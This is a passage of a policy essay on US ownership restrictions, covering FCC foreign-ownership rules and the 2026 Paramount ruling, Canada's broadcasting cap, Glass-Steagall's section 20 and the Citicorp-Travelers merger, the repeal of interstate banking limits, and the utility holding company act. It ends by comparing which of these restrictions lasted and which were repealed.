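The FCC calculates a foreign investor's indirect equity by multiplying the percentages at each step of the ownership chain. Suppose a foreign investor holds 30 percent of Company A, and Company A holds 40 percent of Company B, the broadcaster's parent. The investor's equity in the parent is 30 percent of 40 percent, or 12 percent.

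The FCC counts votes the same way, except that it treats a company's share as 100 percent at any step where the company has at least half of the next company's votes or actually controls it with fewer. The first and third rows below follow the worked examples in the FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026), and the second applies the same rule to a smaller stake that carries control.

| Company A's stake in the parent | Investor's equity in the parent | Investor's votes in the parent |
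|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, without control | 30% × 40% = 12% | 30% × 40% = 12% |
| 40 percent, with actual control | 30% × 40% = 12% | 30% × 100% = 30% |
| 70 percent | 30% × 70% = 21% | 30% × 100% = 30% |

In the first two rows, the investor has put in the same money and owns the same shares. But in the second, Company A controls the parent, so a 30 percent say in Company A counts as 30 percent of the votes in the parent. That is over the benchmark, so the broadcaster needs permission. Because the rule tests for actual control, an investor cannot shrink its votes on paper by adding more companies to the chain.

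In a partnership, the FCC assumes that each partner holds all of the partnership's votes unless the partnership agreement keeps that partner out of management. A partner kept out of management counts only for its share of the equity.

### From Murdoch's citizenship to full foreign ownership

In 1985 Rupert Murdoch, an Australian newspaper owner, was buying a group of American television stations from Metromedia. He could not have controlled them as a foreigner, so he became a US citizen that September. The stations became the core of the Fox network.

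Rupert Murdoch held most of the votes in the American company that owned the Fox stations, so becoming a US citizen brought its foreign-held votes under the cap. But his Australian company, News Corporation, had supplied nearly all of its equity. In 1995, after the civil rights organisation NAACP challenged the arrangement, the FCC decided to consider who had supplied the capital as well as who held the shares. Measured that way, Fox's foreign ownership was far above the 25 percent limit. The FCC found that Fox had not meant to deceive it, and let the company keep its structure because it judged that forcing a reorganisation would not serve the public interest.

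The Fox decision showed that the FCC could excuse a broadcaster already over the limit, but it was still unclear whether a new investor could expect the same treatment. The FCC had long been more willing to approve foreign owners for telephone companies, although the same sentence of the statute covers both industries. According to an official summary of a 2013 order on telephone companies, published by govinfo, the FCC has discretion to let foreign owners hold up to 100 percent of the parent's equity and votes.

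In November 2013 the FCC issued *Commission Policies and Procedures Under Section 310(b)(4) of the Communications Act* to remove "apparent uncertainty" about foreign ownership of broadcasters. It would judge any proposal above 25 percent case by case. Broadcasters, public interest groups and the financial industry had all asked for this clarification, according to the summary on govinfo.

Pandora, a listed music-streaming company, was an early applicant, seeking to buy a radio station in South Dakota. It could not show who owned many of its shares because investors hold them through brokers. The FCC approved the application in 2015, and in 2016 it changed the rules to make it easier for companies to calculate their foreign ownership and to petition for approval.

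*Contents of petitions for declaratory ruling under section 310(b)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires a listed company to count the foreign shareholders it knows about or reasonably should know about. If it finds one with 6 percent and another with 4 percent, its foreign ownership is 10 percent, even if it has smaller foreign shareholders it could not have identified. To exceed 25 percent, a company must name each foreign investor with more than 5 percent, or more than 10 percent for some passive institutions, and get that investor approved.

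Once the FCC approves a company's petition, the 25 percent benchmark largely stops constraining that company. Other foreign investors may then together buy up to all of the parent, as long as none of them passes the individual threshold or gains control without permission. In effect, the FCC has replaced a limit on total foreign ownership with a check on each large foreign owner.

In early 2017 the FCC allowed full foreign ownership of a broadcaster for the first time, when it let an Australian couple, Richard and Sharon Burns, buy Frontier Media, which owned radio stations in Alaska and elsewhere. Unlike Murdoch, they did not have to become American citizens. Congress had not changed the percentage limits in the 32 years between the two purchases.

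### The order of January 2026

The FCC's latest order on foreign ownership, adopted in January 2026 and in force since May 11, mostly codifies its staff's practices from the past decade (FCC, 2026). All three commissioners voted for it.

The main new benefit is for private companies. Since 2016, a listed company that accidentally exceeded its foreign ownership limit could usually correct the breach without a penalty, while private companies risked enforcement action for the same mistake. Many of them have investment funds among their owners, and told the FCC that they found it hard to control changes inside those funds.

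Suppose a private company's foreign ownership rises from 24 to 27 percent because a fund that owns part of it has taken on new foreign investors. Under the remedial procedure:

- The company must notify the FCC within 10 days of learning about the change.
- Within 30 days of learning about it, it must either petition for approval or fix the problem, for example by buying back the shares.
- It must show that the breach was beyond its control and that it could not reasonably have known about or foreseen it.
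- If it petitions, the foreign investors can normally keep their shares while the FCC decides. If the FCC refuses, the company has 30 days to get back within the limit.

A company that meets these conditions can expect no penalty. The FCC may still demand immediate action if an investor poses a national security concern. An investor that uses a trust, proxy or contract to evade the limits gets no such protection, and the FCC can order it to sell.

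In the order, the FCC turned down the National Association of Broadcasters' requests for deadlines on petitions and for faster security reviews of known investors and investors from allied countries. It also rejected a private citizen's proposal to ban foreign ownership altogether, and clarified that a foreign investor does not have to live in the United States.

### Gulf money in Paramount

The largest test of this system was Paramount's $81 billion bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN and HBO. David Ellison's family controls Paramount. The sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi agreed to invest $24 billion to help pay for the deal. The FCC could review the deal only because Paramount owns CBS and its stations, since cable channels and streaming services don't need broadcast licences.

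According to the FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026), the Saudi fund would hold 15.1 percent of the equity, Abu Dhabi's 12.8 percent and Qatar's 10.6 percent. Together with other foreign investors, they would hold 49.5 percent. None of the three funds would have a vote. The Ellison family owns 77.5 percent of the voting shares, and RedBird, an American investment firm, owns the rest.

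Paramount had to petition the FCC over the deal even though the foreign funds' shares were non-voting. When the FCC decides which investors need approval, it treats a holder of non-voting shares as having votes in proportion to its equity, so it counted the Saudi fund as if it had 15.1 percent of the votes. Paramount had long maintained that the funds' lack of voting representatives on its board largely settled the foreign ownership issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount wants FCC to approve increased foreign ownership* (2026).

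The FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles broadcasting, granted the petition on September 17, 146 days after Paramount filed it. TV Technology's *FCC's Media Bureau Grants Paramount Foreign Ownership Waiver* reports that the bureau was persuaded the funds would be unable "to wield any influence, let alone control" over the stations. The bureau accepted Paramount's assurance that nobody would interfere with editorial decisions. Paramount must return to the FCC before giving the funds voting or other additional rights. A committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment in telecommunications had recommended approval, with conditions to protect consumers' data.

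Much of the criticism was about another part of the ruling, which cleared Paramount for up to 100 percent foreign equity, as it had requested (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds*). The rules give every successful petitioner a similar allowance, and each large new investor still needs approval, so this is less drastic than it sounds. But Paramount also asked for advance permission for each of the three funds to go up to 20 percent. If all three did, foreign governments would own 60 percent of the equity.

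In 2026 the FCC also approved a less prominent petition from Connoisseur Media, whose subsidiaries hold the licences of more than 175 radio stations. Its owners included a UK citizen and entities organised in the Cayman Islands. The company petitioned in November 2025, amended the petition in April and received permission in August to exceed 25 percent foreign ownership, according to the FCC's *Connoisseur Media Holdco, Inc* (2026) and an earlier FCC notice (2026). In both cases FCC staff made the decision without a vote of the commissioners.

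The Paramount deal had not closed by then. California and 11 other states are suing to stop it on antitrust grounds, and Engadget's *FCC allows Gulf state wealth funds to own nearly half of Paramount-Warner* (2026) reports that a trial is expected next March.

### Is a waivable cap still a cap?

Critics of the Paramount decision believe the FCC has made the rule meaningless. Free Press (2026), a media policy advocacy group, says section 310 prohibits significant foreign investment and that Paramount wanted the agency to waive the prohibition. If 25 percent was meant as a limit, a company with 49.5 percent foreign equity has plainly exceeded it, and the investors in this case are arms of foreign governments, the investors Congress trusted least. Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman, urged the FCC to refuse the request because the stakes were large, concentrated and would be owned by states.

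The critics also doubt that money without votes is harmless. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about law firms, saying that an investor can exert influence by threatening to withdraw its capital. That threat is somewhat weaker here because, once the funds have paid for their Paramount shares, they can sell them to someone else but generally can't take the $24 billion back out of the company. Their influence would be greatest if Paramount expected to need more money from them, which is plausible because it also plans to take on a great deal of debt. Even without instructions, an editor would know which stories might offend a major investor.

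In the FCC's defence, the statute never set an absolute limit of 25 percent on foreign ownership of a broadcaster's parent company. Congress gave the FCC the power to refuse larger holdings, and the FCC examined the investors, consulted the security agencies and imposed conditions. On this reading, the FCC was stricter than the law required for most of the 20th century and has since moved closer to the text. The FCC has a better defence than the bank regulators who loosened rules by reinterpreting them, because Congress expressly gave it this discretion.

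Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, voted for the January order, so she seems to accept case-by-case review. She opposed the Paramount ruling, arguing that the investment "secures influence over what gets said and what gets made" and that the full commission should have voted on it. Her position seems stronger than the claim that any approval above 25 percent defeats the law. Case-by-case review restrains foreign owners only if the reviewer is willing to refuse, and there is reason to doubt that here. The FCC's chairman had supported Paramount's takeover, and the Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump and his officials had been cheering for Ellison to control CNN.

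Counting refusals would help settle the matter, but would miss investors who gave up early. According to a May 2026 statement published by the FCC, the Chinese company Tencent withdrew from the Paramount deal in 2025 after its participation risked triggering a national security review. It later reappeared in reports of a possible investment. If the statement is right, screening deterred at least one large investor for a time, though the review would have been conducted by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States rather than the FCC.

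Foreigners can now exceed the 25 percent limit and own half of a television group or all of a radio company. They still need permission, which lets the government examine each large investor and keep votes away from those it distrusts. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks the 1934 rule was for. If Congress mainly feared foreign control, the Paramount ruling preserved American control on paper. But the ruling let through most of what the rule was written to stop if Congress feared foreign governments having any hold over American news.

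### Canada's firmer cap

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, has no general power to waive the country's cap on foreign ownership. Under a cabinet direction, Canadians must hold at least 80 percent of the votes in a company with a broadcasting licence, and at least two-thirds of the votes in its parent. Foreigners who used both allowances in full could hold 20 percent directly and a third of the parent's 80 percent, or about 46.7 percent altogether. The CRTC must also be satisfied that foreigners do not control the company in fact. It could not have approved a purchase like the one the Australian couple made.

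Canada's rule has still allowed a lot of foreign equity. In 2007 the broadcaster Canwest and the American bank Goldman Sachs bought the television channels of Alliance Atlantis. Goldman Sachs supplied nearly two-thirds of the equity, while Canwest held two-thirds of the votes. The CRTC approved the purchase after requiring changes to the agreement between the two companies. Goldman Sachs's nominal share of the equity was larger than the Gulf funds' would be in Paramount, although Canada's rule is supposed to be stricter than the American one.

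The Canadian rule is therefore firmer about votes and control, but not obviously about money. Neither country's rules cover companies that reach viewers without a broadcasting licence, such as foreign streaming services. As audiences move to streaming, foreign companies have less need to own a broadcaster to reach them, which probably weakens the pressure on both caps.

The Canadian cap and the American limit on foreign votes in airlines have both lasted without a general waiver, so a rule can survive without being waivable. But the power to waive seems to have changed what American broadcasters ask for. The coalition behind the 2013 ruling wanted the FCC to use discretion it already had, and in the latest proceeding the broadcasters' association asked for quicker decisions. Neither request required Congress to raise the 25 percent figure. A company that can get its own deal approved in several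 months has little reason to spend years trying to change the law for everyone, including its competitors.

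## Restrictions that were repealed

Congress has also repealed ownership restrictions that had lasted for decades. It ended the limits on interstate banking in 1994, let banks and securities firms share an owner in 1999, and in 2005 repealed a law that had kept most outside investors from owning electric and gas utilities. Each rule had already weakened before Congress repealed it. A regulator had reinterpreted the rule on banks and securities firms, the states had dropped most of the interstate banking limits themselves, and Congress had exempted many power plants from the utility law.

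### Glass-Steagall and the meaning of "engaged principally"

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies and governments sell shares and bonds. Investment banks often underwrite these securities, so they take the loss if investors don't buy them. Congress believed that combining the two businesses had led to abuses before the 1929 crash.

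*Bank Operating Subsidiaries* (Smoot, 1997) sets out the four main provisions. Section 16 let banks buy and sell most securities only on customers' orders, and section 21 prohibited securities firms from taking deposits. Section 32 stopped banks and securities firms from sharing directors, officers or employees. Section 20, which dealt with ownership, prohibited a bank from being affiliated with (under the same owner as) a company "engaged principally" in underwriting or distributing securities.

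For several decades banks had little reason to challenge these limits, because taking deposits and making loans was a protected and generally profitable business. That began to change in the 1960s, as large companies found they could borrow more cheaply by selling short-term debt, called commercial paper, directly to investors. Savers also moved money out of banks and into competing products. Banks wanted to follow their customers into the securities markets, but Congress repeatedly failed to agree on reform.

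The Federal Reserve could decide what "engaged principally" meant without Congress. In 1987 Bankers Trust, a New York bank, asked to place commercial paper through an affiliate. It argued that a company's principal business is its largest one, which would have let the affiliate earn up to half its revenue from restricted securities. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), the agency chose a stricter reading, under which a company is engaged principally in any business that makes up a "substantial" part of its activity. The agency measured that part by share of revenue.

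Later in 1987 the Federal Reserve ruled that underwriting would not be substantial if it brought in no more than 5 to 10 percent of an affiliate's revenue. It set the limit at 5 percent while it gained experience. In 1989 it raised the limit to 10 percent and let some affiliates underwrite any kind of corporate share or bond. In 1997 it raised the limit to 25 percent. Bankers called these affiliates section 20 subsidiaries.

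The limit applied to a proportion of revenue, so a subsidiary could underwrite more if it also earned more from other business. Suppose one earned $30 million a year from restricted securities:

| Limit on restricted revenue | In force from | Other revenue the subsidiary needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1987 | $570 million |
| 10 percent | 1989 | $270 million |
| 25 percent | March 1997 | $90 million |

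Revenue from trading US government bonds counted as other revenue, because banks could already trade those bonds themselves. A bank's owner could therefore increase the amount of corporate underwriting a subsidiary was allowed to do by putting more government bond trading in it.

The Securities Industry Association, the trade group for investment banks, challenged the early orders in court and mostly lost. The Second Circuit called the language of section 20 "intrinsically ambiguous" and accepted the revenue test. It struck down only a limit on each subsidiary's market share, which left the banks freer than the Federal Reserve had intended.

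### Whether 25 percent was a fair reading

The Federal Reserve defended the 1997 increase by arguing that revenue had become a misleading measure of activity. Underwriting shares and risky bonds earned higher fees than underwriting the safer securities the Fed had approved in 1987, so a subsidiary could exceed the limit without doing more underwriting. Competition had also cut subsidiaries' commissions from ordinary brokerage.

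These changes justify some increase, but they do not explain why the new figure should be 25 percent. The Federal Reserve noted that New York's banking regulator had used 25 percent to interpret the same phrase in state law. It also argued that a business producing less than a quarter of a company's revenue is not automatically a substantial part of the company. That reading of "substantial" is possible but generous.

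Opponents objected that a 25 percent limit would let a bank affiliate with the country's largest investment banks, which Congress had wanted to prevent. The Federal Reserve Board replied that Congress had been concerned with securities firms of the 1920s, many of which probably earned more than 25 percent of their revenue from underwriting and dealing. It added that the accounts it had reviewed did not clearly show that the largest modern firms would meet the limit. But less than two years later, the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *Federal Reserve Approves Merger of Travelers and Citicorp* (1998) reported a widespread belief that few, if any, of the major investment banks exceeded it. If so, section 20 still had some effect on how bank owners organised their securities business, but no longer kept them out of it.

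The Federal Reserve said the statute barred it from raising the figure to 100 percent, even if it found that underwriting posed little risk to banks. A regulator could therefore bypass most of section 20 through interpretation, but only Congress could repeal the section.

The Securities Industry Association also warned that banks would lose interest in a wider reform once the Federal Reserve had given them much of what they wanted. Seven of its members wrote separately to disagree with the association, so the industry that the rule protected was already divided.

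### A merger that the law allowed for five years

In April 1998 Citicorp, the owner of Citibank, and Travelers, a financial company with a large insurance business, announced that they would merge. Travelers owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, but section 20 was hardly an obstacle by then. Salomon Smith Barney and all but one of Travelers' other securities subsidiaries already met the 25 percent limit, and Travelers promised that all of them would.

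Insurance was the harder problem, because the Bank Holding Company Act barred a bank's owner from underwriting most of it. But the act gave new bank holding companies a grace period, so Travelers could buy Citicorp and keep its own insurance companies for two years, or up to five with extensions.

Consumer groups and others argued that Congress had meant the grace period for an orderly sale of prohibited businesses. Consumer Reports (1998) asked the Federal Reserve to reject the merger, or at least to require a plan for selling them within two years. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Approving Formation of a Bank Holding Company* (1998) held that the statute entitled any new bank holding company to the two years, whatever other businesses it owned. The Board accepted Travelers' promise to comply by the deadline, including any extension, and did not require a detailed plan. The prohibited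 businesses would make up less than 15 percent of the combined company's assets.

The Federal Reserve was probably right about the first two years, since the text makes no exception for insurance or for large companies. But it still had to decide whether to approve the merger. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett points out that no company in the earlier cases it cited had fully expected to keep its prohibited businesses beyond the two years. In 1985 the Federal Reserve had refused to let Citibank underwrite property and casualty insurance abroad, calling the business "inherently risky". In its 1998 order, it did not discuss the risks of combining such insurance with banking.

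The law firm suggests that the Federal Reserve had its own interest in approving the merger that created Citigroup. A reform bill before Congress would have made the Fed the overall supervisor of groups like Citigroup, while some other ways of structuring the merger would have put Citigroup outside its authority. Regulators were also competing with each other. According to Smoot, the OCC shelved its proposal to let national banks' subsidiaries do more when members of Congress objected, then adopted it in 1996 after Congress failed to pass a reform.

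The Federal Reserve voted five to one to approve the merger in September 1998, according to CBS News' *Citibank-Travelers Merger OK'd*. National Mortgage News' *Fed OKs Travelers Citicorp Merger* reported that the companies planned to complete it on October 8. Without a change in the law, Citigroup would have had to sell or restructure the prohibited businesses by October 2003 at the latest.

In May 1998 the House passed the reform bill 214 to 213. Investment banks and insurers supported the bill, while several major banks opposed it, mainly because it did not protect banks that sold insurance from hostile state regulators. The two sides had almost switched positions, since banks had earlier wanted reform and investment banks had defended the separation. One likely reason is that the Federal Reserve had loosened the rule mostly in one direction. Banks' owners could enter the securities business,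 but a securities firm that bought a bank had to follow the rules for bank holding companies. Investment banks had lost much of their protection and stood to gain from a law that also opened banking to them.

Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act in 1999, little more than a year after the merger. It is hard to tell how much the merger helped the bill pass, because the bill had been moving forward anyway. But the merger created a very large company that would suffer if Congress again failed to change the law. Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Granted Extension to Complete Divestitures* (2000) reports that the Federal Reserve gave Citigroup an extra year in October 2000 to deal with its remaining prohibited businesses. By then, these made up less than 2 percent of its assets, largely because the new law had made the rest legal.

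The 1999 act repealed only "certain provisions" of Glass-Steagall, as the Congressional Research Service puts it. It repealed sections 20 and 32, on affiliation and shared staff, but kept sections 16 and 21. One company may therefore own both a bank and an investment bank, but the investment bank cannot take deposits. The act also tightened the separation of banking and commerce by stopping new commercial owners from entering banking through thrifts. The old revenue test survived in a small way, as the Federal Reserve Board's *About Securities Underwriting and Dealing Subsidiaries* still describes a section 20 subsidiary that may earn no more than 25 percent of its revenue from restricted securities.

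### Limits on banking across state lines

The second set of repealed rules limited where a bank could do business. Most states restricted how many branches a bank could open within the state, and some allowed none at all (unit banking). Banks also could not open branches in other states. In 1956 Congress limited ownership too, barring a bank holding company from buying a bank in another state unless that state had passed a law allowing it, which no state had done at the time.

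In the nineteenth century many state governments had a financial reason for these limits, because they earned much of their revenue from bank charters and taxes, and local monopolies were more profitable to tax. Economides, Hubbard and Palia argue in *The Political Economy of Branching Restrictions and Deposit Insurance* that the federal branching rules were probably meant to help small banks that could not compete with large ones. Small banks certainly defended the limits later.

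Because the states removed their limits in different years, researchers can compare states that acted early with those that waited. In *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999), Kroszner and Strahan studied when each state first let banks expand within its borders by buying other banks and turning them into branches. They chose this reform because it had the largest effects on banks and on economic growth.

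Twelve jurisdictions, including Washington, D.C., had allowed this kind of branching before 1970. Of the other 39, six changed their laws in the 1970s, 24 in the 1980s and six between 1990 and 1992, when the study's data end. Arkansas, Iowa and Minnesota had still not done so.

### Who delayed the change

Kroszner and Strahan tested two theories of why governments remove regulations. According to the private-interest theory, a rule lasts while the people who profit from it are stronger than those who would gain from its removal. According to the public-interest theory, governments remove a rule when it does too much harm. The theories make opposite predictions about states that restricted branching, where small banks cost more to run. The public-interest theory predicts earlier repeal in states where small banks held more of the banking business, because the restriction cost the public more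 there. The private-interest theory predicts later repeal in those states, because small banks had more power to defend the restriction.

The researchers used a hazard model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. The hazard is the chance that a state changes its law in a given year if it has not done so already. Their model was:

h(t) = p·t^(p−1) · exp(x′β)

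Here t is the number of years since 1970, and x is a list of the state's characteristics, such as the share of bank assets held by small banks. The weights β measure how much each characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. If p is greater than 1, the chance of repeal rises over time even if the state's characteristics stay the same.

The same model can be written in terms of T, the number of years until repeal:

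ln T = x′β* + ε

Each β* is roughly the proportional change in waiting time when a characteristic rises by one unit, and ε is the part the model doesn't explain. For small banks' share of assets, β* was 6.48. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 0.05, corresponds to a wait about 30 percent longer, or about 4.7 years when applied to the average wait of 15.8 years.

The model used 637 observations, one for each state in each year until the state changed its law. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic.

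| State characteristic | Effect on timing | Which theory predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of bank assets | 4.7 years later | Private interest |
| Size of the insurance industry, where banks may sell insurance | 3.5 years later | Private interest |
| Small banks' capital compared with large banks' | 2.4 years later | Both |
| Share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees | About 3 years earlier | Both |
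| Democratic control of state government | About 2 years later | Neither |

Insurers affected the timing of repeal because larger bank networks could compete with them. Small businesses wanted repeal because they relied on bank credit and stood to gain from competition between lenders. Neither the interest rates banks charged nor the rate of bank failures had a significant effect on timing, although high rates should have hastened repeal if legislatures were responding to harm.

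The same interests affected voting in Congress. In November 1991 the House voted 210 to 208 to add interstate branching to a banking bill, which later failed. A one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share in a member's state made the member about 17 percent less likely to vote for the amendment. In states where banks could sell insurance, a larger insurance industry also reduced support, but by less.

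The result for small banks is the strongest in the study. It held in comparisons of states within the same region, while the insurance result largely disappeared. But it came mostly from differences between states, and only a little from changes within a state over time. States with many small banks may have differed in other ways that also delayed repeal. The study is therefore better evidence about which states acted first than about why repeal began in the 1970s.

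### How technology weakened the small banks' case

Kroszner and Strahan attribute the start of repeal partly to new technology. A branching limit is valuable to a small bank if its customers have no alternative. Cash machines, which made it easier to use a bank without visiting a branch, grew in number from 9,750 in 1978 to more than 61,000 in 1985. Money market funds, which let savers earn market interest and often write cheques, grew from $4 billion in 1975 to $242 billion in 1985. Cheaper telephone calls and travel also made distant banks more convenient.

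Small banks also lost the lending advantage of knowing which local borrowers were reliable, because credit scoring let large banks estimate the risk from data. Large banks therefore had more to gain from entering small towns, and small banks had less to gain from a rule that kept large banks out. Small banks' share of national banking assets fell from 24 percent in 1960 to 17 percent in 1980, before most states had repealed the rule.

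This explanation fits the timing, but other national changes could have had the same effect. The researchers suggest that rising bank failures made the public more aware of the drawbacks of confining banks to one area, and that opinion may have turned against regulation generally. A comparison between states cannot easily separate causes that affected all of them at once.

### How one state's opening led to another's

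In 1975, Maine passed the first law letting out-of-state companies buy a state's banks. Only four more states had done the same by the end of 1983, but between 1984 and 1988 another 38 jurisdictions joined regional or national arrangements to let each other's companies buy their banks. In 1982, Congress also let any bank holding company buy a failed bank regardless of state law.

Suppose Georgia will let Florida companies buy its banks only if Florida gives Georgia companies the same right. A large Florida bank that wants to expand into Georgia then has a reason to lobby its own legislature to grant that right. If Tennessee joins on the same terms, the Florida bank has more to gain. Owners of small banks may also benefit, because more potential buyers can mean a higher price if they sell.

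A state that kept its limit on bank ownership shut its own banks out of neighbouring markets. Air treaties instead discourage repeal, because a country that drops its limit on foreign ownership of airlines may lose international routes.

According to Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, Hawaii was the only state that still barred out-of-state bank owners by 1990. Kroszner and Strahan's table lists later opening dates for four other states, but all four had opened by 1993. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 mostly extended nationwide what states had already allowed, and added interstate branching. States could opt out of interstate branching until mid-1997, but only Texas and Montana did.

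### The law that kept utilities local

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 restricted who could own electric and gas utilities. In the early twentieth century, a few holding companies had gained control of much of the industry. They used their utilities' steady income to support riskier businesses, and many investors in utility shares lost their savings when those businesses failed.

The act covered any company with at least 10 percent of a utility's votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006). It also covered anyone the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found to have a controlling influence. A holding company's electric utilities had to form a single connected system in one area or region. Its other businesses had to be "reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate"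 to the utility. Its companies had to sell to each other at cost.

Under the act, an oil company that bought 15 percent of an electric utility would have become a holding company and probably have had to give up most of its oil business. A utility in Ohio could not normally buy a utility in Oregon, because the two would not form a single regional system. Melnyk and Lamb (2006), lawyers who worked on such deals, say that the act kept the industry relatively fragmented for decades.

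Congress left the act virtually unchanged until 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Regulatory Reform* (2005). That year it exempted the owners of certain renewable power plants and of plants that produce both electricity and useful heat. In 1992 it exempted independent generators that sell only to the wholesale market. Investors barred from owning a local utility could now own power plants that sold electricity to it. Other holding companies claimed exemptions by certifying that they qualified, and in 2005 the GAO recommended that the SEC review those claims regularly.

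The first important change therefore came from Congress, which let outside investors enter electricity generation while keeping them out of the local monopolies. The exemptions probably made full repeal easier to imagine, because they showed that companies outside the traditional industry could run power plants. They might also have reduced the demand for repeal by giving investors another way to enter the industry. Lobbying records from utilities and their rivals would help show which effect was stronger.

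### A regulator that wanted its own law repealed

The SEC, which enforced the act, came to oppose it. Its staff recommended conditional repeal in 1995, and the agency called for repeal more than once. *Whither PUHCA* (1995), an article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, called the act an "anachronism" because accounting, credit ratings and state and federal regulation had all improved since 1935.

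Supporters of repeal said that the act discouraged new investors and held back spending on transmission lines. Opponents replied that it still prevented utilities from charging captive customers for the losses of other businesses. The improvement in regulation weakens the opponents' case but does not fully answer it, because regulators must still find a hidden cost before they can keep it out of customers' bills.

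The SEC had less room to reinterpret its statute than the Federal Reserve had with section 20. "Engaged principally" can mean almost any percentage, but a requirement that power systems connect within a single region is harder to interpret loosely. In 2002 a federal appeals court sent back the SEC's approval of a merger between American Electric Power and Central and South West. Melnyk and Lamb note that the court wanted a better explanation of how the combined company could be a single connected system in one region.

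Congress repealed the act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, effective February 2006. The new law gave state regulators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, access to holding companies' accounts. FERC must also approve utility mergers and many large acquisitions, and antitrust law still applies. But FERC said the replacement act was "primarily a 'books and records' statute", and it declined to write new rules against utilities subsidising other businesses unless its existing ones proved inadequate.

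Before 2006, the law stopped most companies with other large businesses from owning a utility. Regulators now have to examine a utility's dealings with its owner's other companies and stop it from charging customers for improper costs. Outside investors can provide capital that the old law kept out, but customers depend more on regulators noticing a bad transaction in the accounts.

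## What the lasting restrictions had in common

Two features nearly separate the four ownership restrictions that lasted from the three that Congress repealed, though no single feature does so completely. New events kept reminding the public why the lasting rules existed, and the people who profited from those rules mostly stayed united in defending them. Licences, tests of control and partial substitutes for ownership were about as common among the repealed rules as among the lasting ones, so they don't explain the difference on their own.

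### Six features compared

The table compares all seven restrictions on six features:

- Licence: the business, or a professional it depends on, needs official permission to operate and may lose it for breaking the ownership rule.
- Organised beneficiaries: a trade association, union or professional body represents people who earn more because of the rule, and campaigns to keep it.
- Several consents: bodies outside Congress must also agree before investors get the full benefit of repeal. The House, Senate and president don't count here, because nearly every case involved them.
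- Lawful substitute: investors can legally get part of what ownership would give them.
- Two-part test: the rule sets a numerical limit and also has an actual-control test for investors who stay under it.
- Renewed public reason: events since the rule's adoption have given people who don't profit from it a reason to support it.

| Restriction | Licence | Organised beneficiaries | Several consents | Lawful substitute | Two-part test | Renewed public reason |
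|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial owners of banks (lasting) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Outside owners of law firms (lasting) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Foreign owners of airlines (lasting) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign owners of broadcasters (lasting) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared owners of banks and securities firms (repealed 1999) | Yes | Divided | No | Yes | No | No |
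| Out-of-state owners of banks (repealed 1994) | Yes | Divided | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Outside owners of utilities (repealed 2005) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

"Divided" means that some of the beneficiaries had stopped defending the rule by the time Congress repealed it.

Several of these entries are debatable. The "Yes" for organised beneficiaries of the airline rule depends on the unions, which opposed each major proposal to relax it. The airlines disagreed with one another in 2005, much as securities firms did in the 1990s, so another scorer might write "Divided". Broadcasters get a "No" because their trade association has asked for quicker approval of foreign investors, and the rule's most visible defenders are advocacy groups that earn nothing from it. The utility law is hard to score because it protected local companies from outside buyers but also stopped them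 from expanding.

Congress could raise the American airline ownership limit on its own, but an airline that flies abroad would still need foreign governments to accept its new owners. The law firm rule is marked "Yes" for several consents because national repeal would require dozens of state courts to act, although Arizona needed nobody's permission to open its own market. States could also admit out-of-state bank owners without anyone else's permission.

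Only the separation of banks and securities firms lacked the two-part test. A subsidiary below the Federal Reserve's revenue limit complied, even if the bank's owner wanted it mainly for underwriting. The licence entry for utilities is "Partly" because the federal law mainly threatened to make owners sell, not to take away utilities' right to operate.

The hardest thing to judge is whether the public reason for a restriction still holds. Wars have renewed the case for American control of airlines, and investments by foreign governments have done the same for broadcasters. Wal-Mart's application revived fears about commercial ownership of banks, but there is still no hard evidence of harm. For most of its history, the law firm rule prevented the events that might have shown whether it was needed. Such events have occurred only since 2021, in Arizona. The utility law is an awkward case because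 Congress repealed it less than four years after Enron, an energy trader that owned an electric utility in Oregon, went bankrupt in 2001.

### Licences and tests of control

A licensing requirement lets a regulator stop a prohibited owner before it starts business. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938, and that the FDIC had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. The FDIC later used the same power to stall Wal-Mart's entry into banking.

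All four lasting restrictions applied to businesses that needed a licence, but so did at least two of the repealed ones. Licensing therefore can't explain why the outcomes differed, though it may still be necessary for a restriction to last. Stigler points out that some occupations are hard to close to newcomers, and gives the example of enforcing a limit on the number of domestic servants. An ownership rule for businesses that need no licence might fail because it is similarly hard to enforce, but none of the seven cases tests this.

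A good definition of control makes a rule harder to evade, but it does little to stop a legislature from repealing the rule. In the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, Congress used the same definition of control to keep commercial companies out of banking and to keep bank holding companies from expanding into other states. Congress later abandoned the interstate limit but kept the separation from commerce.

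### Why small groups can keep a rule

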